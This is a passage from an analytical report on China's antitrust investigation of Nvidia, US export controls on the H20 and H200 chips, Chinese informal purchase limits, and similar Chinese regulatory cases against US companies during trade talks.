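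SAMR presents the case as ordinary enforcement. In the statement quoted in AFP's *China says Nvidia 'violated' antitrust law*, the agency says only that a preliminary investigation established a violation and that it will therefore investigate further. This account has some support. Nvidia promised to keep supplying China, then stopped supplying its best chips. Lawyers cited in Fox Business' *China says Nvidia violated antitrust law* thought that obeying US controls had left the company exposed. Nine months is also a believable length for a preliminary investigation.

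The pace since then is harder to defend on those grounds. Chinese authorities investigated and fined Qualcomm in about fifteen months in 2013–15, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba in less than four months in 2020–21. The Nvidia case has lasted nearly two years, even though SAMR had decided by September 2025 that there was a violation. The legal question is unusual, which could account for part of the delay.

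The probe is most likely a mixture of enforcement and bargaining. SAMR had a real, if debatable, complaint about a promise Nvidia had made. The state of relations with Washington probably determined when SAMR opened the case and when it announced its finding, and probably also explains why it still hasn't issued a decision. The evidence for this is strongest for the announcement, where there is a sourced report of deliberate delay as well as a striking date. For the opening, the evidence is mostly the sequence of events, and for the lack of a decision, it is an inference from SAMR's inaction.

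### Did Washington give anything up for it?

Using the case for bargaining is not the same as getting something for it. MOFCOM's account of the 2025 truce makes this fairly easy to check, because it matches nearly every US concession with a Chinese one:

| US concession | Matching Chinese step |
|---|---|
| Remove a 10% tariff linked to the drug fentanyl and suspend a 24% tariff for another year | Adjust China's counter-tariffs |
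| Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspend the export controls of 9 October for a year |
| Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year | Suspend China's countermeasures for a year |
| Extend certain exemptions from tariffs | Extend China's own exemptions |

The White House fact sheet lists the same US concessions and no others. Neither government ties any of them to Nvidia or to antitrust. Only the suspension of the Affiliates Rule concerns export controls, and China suspended its 9 October controls in exchange. Washington had announced that rule two weeks after SAMR's finding, so the finding hadn't deterred it from tightening the Entity List.

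Washington later loosened its chip controls. From February 2026 it licensed small shipments of the H200 to China, a much stronger chip than the H20. But Nvidia wanted those sales for its own reasons, and the published terms of the truce don't mention them.

The chip cases as a group may have made American negotiators a little more generous, but the effect was probably small. Each US concession was matched by something other than the chip cases, and when Bessent complained publicly ten months later, with the Nvidia case still open, his complaint was about farm goods. Nobody outside the talks can separate the effect of the chip cases from the pressure of the rare-earth controls, which threatened factories across the United States and its allies.

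## How does the probe fit with China's other actions against Nvidia and US firms?

While SAMR investigated whether Nvidia had supplied China with inferior chips, other Chinese agencies told companies not to buy them. In 2025 they focused on the H20, the best known of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips.

### The H20, April to November 2025

In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly, under existing export rules, that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed the notice to investors. It already had H20 stock and had committed to buying more from suppliers. The chip was designed for China and had little use elsewhere, so the company took a $4.5 billion charge.

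Washington reversed itself within three months. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had promised it licences, and it received the first in August. In return, officials expected 15% of the revenue. President Trump confirmed this publicly, but no regulation followed, and lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

China objected before the first licence arrived. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track a chip or switch it off remotely. Its public announcement cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The CAC published no technical evidence, but it pointed to real proposals by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia warns investors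 that the US government may require "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms", though it denies that the H20 has any built-in vulnerability.

China's next steps were much less official. In August Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that America wasn't selling China even its third-best chips. On 17 September, two days after SAMR's preliminary finding, the same newspaper reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer reduced-performance chip.

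All these reports relied on unnamed sources, and no agency published the instructions or a legal basis for them. But Nvidia's filings broadly support the reports. The company writes that the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed to comply with US controls.

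By November 2025 Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its quarterly report. A 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200, December 2025 to November 2026

After meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has roughly seven times the H20's computing speed. In January 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule to review applications one by one. It later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

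The US government also found a sounder way to take its share. The licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so bringing it in for inspection makes it an import, and the government charges a 25% tariff on it. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of that cost on to customers.

Chinese import approval then became the main obstacle. Reuters reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that customs officials had told import agents not to bring in H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. China does not appear to have published a general rule behind these limits, but Nvidia confirms that the Chinese government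 restricted the sales. Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion for unsold H200s and related purchase commitments.

Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China rose for a while. They were under $0.9 billion in the three months to July 2026, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, and $2.4 billion in the next quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion total that Nvidia reported. But on 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecast included none.

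Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. China's import limits are an obvious possible reason, but not the only one. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier amid US scrutiny of his and the company's ties to China. Washington also issued new export rules the day before Kress spoke, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

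Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This widely repeated number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales, which came to less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters to October. Even at a cautious guess of $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion. Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of the stock and hadn't counted it as sold, or some chips came through other sellers, or the number is too high.

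### Do Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips?

The import limits matter because Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but Reuters found a good deal of remaining demand when it reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It identified projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia processors, as reported in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

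The total covers buildings and power systems as well as processors, and it combines plans and signed contracts with finished installations, so it doesn't measure chip sales. For one site in Gansu province, Reuters couldn't tell whether the thousands of expected chips had ever arrived. The review is therefore good evidence that buyers across China, including universities and ventures backed by local governments, still base their plans on Nvidia chips, but much weaker evidence of how many they have.

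Other evidence also suggests that Chinese users have continued to get Nvidia chips. The market researcher IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of AI-accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's figure of zero, though he was talking about what Nvidia itself could sell, and IDC's estimate doesn't establish how the chips reached their users. According to procurement records cited in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October.

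High prices also suggest that buyers still want Nvidia's chips and that supply is short. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university procurement result listing two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. By late October, a mainland quote for an eight-chip server was about triple the price a year earlier, though it may not reflect an actual sale.

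### Why fault Nvidia for selling chips that China discourages?

SAMR's complaint and the purchase guidance clearly have different aims. A regulator that wanted Chinese customers to get better Nvidia chips would presumably welcome the H200, but the Chinese government has kept most of those chips out. Still, the two policies don't strictly contradict each other. Nvidia started selling its weaker chips to China in 2022, and the guidance began in the summer of 2025, so SAMR could fault the company for the earlier years whatever other agencies did later.

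China may have been refusing poor chips to get better ones. This fits the events of 2025 quite well, as Chinese agencies discouraged the H20, SAMR objected to "degraded products", and by the end of the year Trump had offered a far stronger chip. China's response to that offer fits less well. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, only a tenth of the reported American allowance. China may have been holding out for something better still, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. However, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory. That would mainly help Chinese companies make their own AI chips.

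Protecting domestic chipmakers explains more. In its report on the RTX Pro 6000D, the Financial Times said regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's and had concluded that the Chinese chips were about as good as the versions the US allowed into China. If so, China had most reason to keep out chips like the H20, because they competed directly with what Huawei and others could already make. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Such orders guarantee Chinese manufacturers customers while their products and software are still catching up.

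The main objection to this reading is that China did let some H200s in. Rationing could explain this, since leading AI developers need some of the best chips to compete with American developers, while less demanding buyers can use domestic chips. Protection also need not be purely commercial. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, which gives China a good reason not to build a national industry on it, whether or not the chip contains a backdoor.

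Alternatively, the agencies may have acted independently. SAMR enforces merger conditions, the CAC handles data security, and China's planning and industry ministries promote domestic manufacturing. Each had its own reasons to act against Nvidia, and SAMR opened its case eight months before the CAC summoned the company. Nvidia cites, as another example, a government plan that endorses standards for computing performance per watt in data centres. Officials could apply those standards in a way that excludes Nvidia's chips, and the H20 is vulnerable because the US limits forced Nvidia to cut its computing speed.

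The agencies' separate mandates probably explain why their legal arguments differ. They explain the timing less well, since SAMR's finding came during trade talks and the reported CAC order came two days later, just after the talks ended. The agencies may have built their cases independently while senior officials decided when to use them.

Self-sufficiency is the best explanation of the purchase limits, and a desire for better chips is at most a secondary motive. Self-sufficiency doesn't explain the antitrust case nearly as well, because China could keep Nvidia's chips out without accusing the company of breaking a merger promise. China can pursue both policies more easily because its guidance is informal. Without a published ban, SAMR doesn't have to explain why Nvidia should supply chips that China won't let in. Nvidia also has less to cite in its defence, although it could point to its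 unused American licences.

### Cases against other US companies

Several other American companies have faced Chinese regulators at tense moments in the trade dispute.

| Case | What came just before | Legal tool | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm–NXP | US tariffs and a ban on American sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE | Merger review | Lapsed July 2018 | No approval; Qualcomm gave up |
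| Micron | US chip controls of October 2022, then matching steps by allies | CAC cybersecurity review | March–May 2023 | Partial sales ban |
| Google | A new 10% US tariff | SAMR antitrust investigation | Opened February 2025 | Reportedly dropped September 2025 |
| DuPont | Trump's worldwide tariffs | SAMR antitrust investigation | Opened April 2025 | Suspended July 2025 |
| Qualcomm–Autotalks | The US Affiliates Rule | SAMR investigation of an unreported merger | Opened October 2025 | No penalty announced at the time of the truce |

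The Google and DuPont cases look most like bargaining tools. SAMR announced the Google investigation within minutes of the new tariff taking effect. Google's search engine had been unavailable in mainland China for years, so the company had relatively little to lose there, although Chinese phone makers use its Android software. SAMR announced the DuPont case on the day China retaliated against Trump's tariffs, and suspended it six days before trade talks in Stockholm.

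Neither case clearly shows China dropping an investigation in return for a US concession. China suspended its DuPont investigation a week after Nvidia announced that Washington would allow H20 sales, but neither government linked the two. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the end of the Google case a few days after the Madrid talks, where the main result was the framework on TikTok. It also reported that China was shifting its attention to Nvidia, which suggests China was concentrating its pressure on a more valuable target rather than simply easing off.

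The clearest exchange involved SAMR's approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of the engineering-software company Ansys. Synopsys, a leading American maker of chip-design software, was waiting for that approval in May 2025 when Washington restricted sales of such software to China. Washington lifted the restrictions in early July, and SAMR approved the deal, with conditions, less than two weeks later.

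Qualcomm's bid for NXP shows that a US concession doesn't always secure Chinese approval for a deal. Washington lifted its ban on sales to ZTE on 13 July 2018, but the $44 billion deal still lapsed later that month without Chinese approval. Washington had begun charging new tariffs on Chinese goods a week before lifting the ban, so China had both a concession and a new penalty to weigh. China's commerce ministry denied any connection between the deal's failure and the trade dispute. That denial became harder to believe in December, when the White House said that Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm presented it again, though Qualcomm was no longer pursuing it.

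The Micron case involved a different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and ended in a decision. In May 2023, the CAC ruled that Micron's memory chips posed a security risk and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them, but it gave almost no technical detail. The White House's account of the 2025 truce covers Chinese "investigations" of chip companies and countermeasures taken since March 2025, so the Micron ban fell outside both.

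SAMR's complaint about Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles exchange safety data, had more legal substance than its timing suggests. According to SAMR, it told Qualcomm in March 2024 to notify it of the deal. Qualcomm replied that it was abandoning the purchase, then completed it in June 2025 without notifying SAMR. The agency said Qualcomm had admitted these facts. But SAMR announced the case four months after the deal closed, a day after China's new rare-earth controls and three weeks before Trump met Xi.

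Nvidia's case is harder to drop quietly than Google's or DuPont's because SAMR has already declared that Nvidia broke the law, whereas it had announced no such finding against the other two. That may be partly why the Nvidia case outlasted theirs. These cases are also a skewed sample, since disputes attract more attention than routine approvals. For example, SAMR cleared AMD's purchase of Xilinx in January 2022, when relations with Washington were poor.

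### Antitrust as an economic weapon

Suspicion of Chinese antitrust enforcement is older than the dispute over AI chips. In 2014 the US Chamber of Commerce argued in *Competing Interests in China's Competition Law Enforcement* that Chinese agencies were using the Anti-Monopoly Law to serve industrial policy. In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang traces much of China's enforcement to the agencies' interests and wide discretion, which courts seldom check. Companies usually prefer to cooperate, because fighting the regulator could damage their wider business in China. In her view, these features also make antitrust a convenient weapon in a technology war with the United States.

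Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argues that states with authority over central points in global networks can cut rivals off from them. The United States has such authority in chip design and chipmaking equipment. China's position in advanced AI chips is weaker, but a large company that wants to sell in China usually can't complete a major merger without SAMR's approval. Antitrust thus gives China some influence over computing technology that it neither owns nor makes. An antitrust case is also easy to open, aim at one company and suspend later.

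Defenders of China can fairly point to similar conduct by the US, which has restricted Chinese companies' access to chips on national-security grounds and has also mixed law enforcement with trade negotiations. Trump eased the penalties on ZTE in 2018 after an appeal from Xi. Later that year he told Reuters that he would intervene in the criminal case against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, if it would help him get a trade deal. The US demand for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales had a weaker legal basis than SAMR's merger conditions. These precedents make the Nvidia case less unusual, though they don't make it legally sound.

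A second reply is that regulators elsewhere also worry about Nvidia's market power. Nvidia reports that competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea have made broad requests for information about its GPU sales, how it allocates supply and its investments in AI developers. France's authority is asking whether gaming and data-centre GPUs are separate product categories. These inquiries show that a regulator can have honest reasons to look closely at Nvidia. But they lend little support to SAMR's particular theory, since Nvidia doesn't report that any of these regulators treats obeying US export controls as unfair to customers.

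Merger review is also broader under Chinese law than under American law. The Anti-Monopoly Law requires SAMR to consider a merger's effect on national economic development as well as on competition, so critics who accuse SAMR of pursuing industrial policy are partly describing its legal duty. The more serious charge is that the timing and outcome of its cases depend on negotiations with Washington, which the statute does not require.

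That could hurt China. A company accepts merger conditions because it expects to know what they require and to be left alone if it complies. If it thinks SAMR will reinterpret the conditions whenever relations with Washington worsen, it has less reason to agree to them and more reason to avoid Chinese review or invest elsewhere. The size of this effect is uncertain. By the commerce ministry's count, foreign direct investment in China fell by 27% in 2024, but a weak economy and US restrictions contributed, and the Nvidia case only began that December. Companies that depend on Chinese customers may keep accepting SAMR's terms anyway, as Synopsys did in July 2025.
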